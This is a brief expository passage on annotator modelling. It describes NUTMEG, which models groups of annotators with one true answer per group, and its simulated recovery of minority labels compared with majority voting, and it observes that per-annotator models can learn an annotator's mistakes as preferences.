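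*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) models groups of annotators instead of individuals. It assumes that each group has one true answer per item, and that each annotator either gives their group's answer or answers carelessly. In simulations with a 20% minority and five labels per item, the method recovered most of both groups' answers, while majority voting lost more of the minority's answers as the groups disagreed more. The answers recovered for the minority were still less accurate, because the data was sparse. With five labels per item, about a third of items would have no label from a 20% minority, and about three quarters would have none from a 5% minority.

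Knowing which annotator made a choice doesn't show whether the choice was a mistake. An annotator who never opens links may consistently prefer replies with broken links, and a model of that annotator would learn this mistake as a preference.
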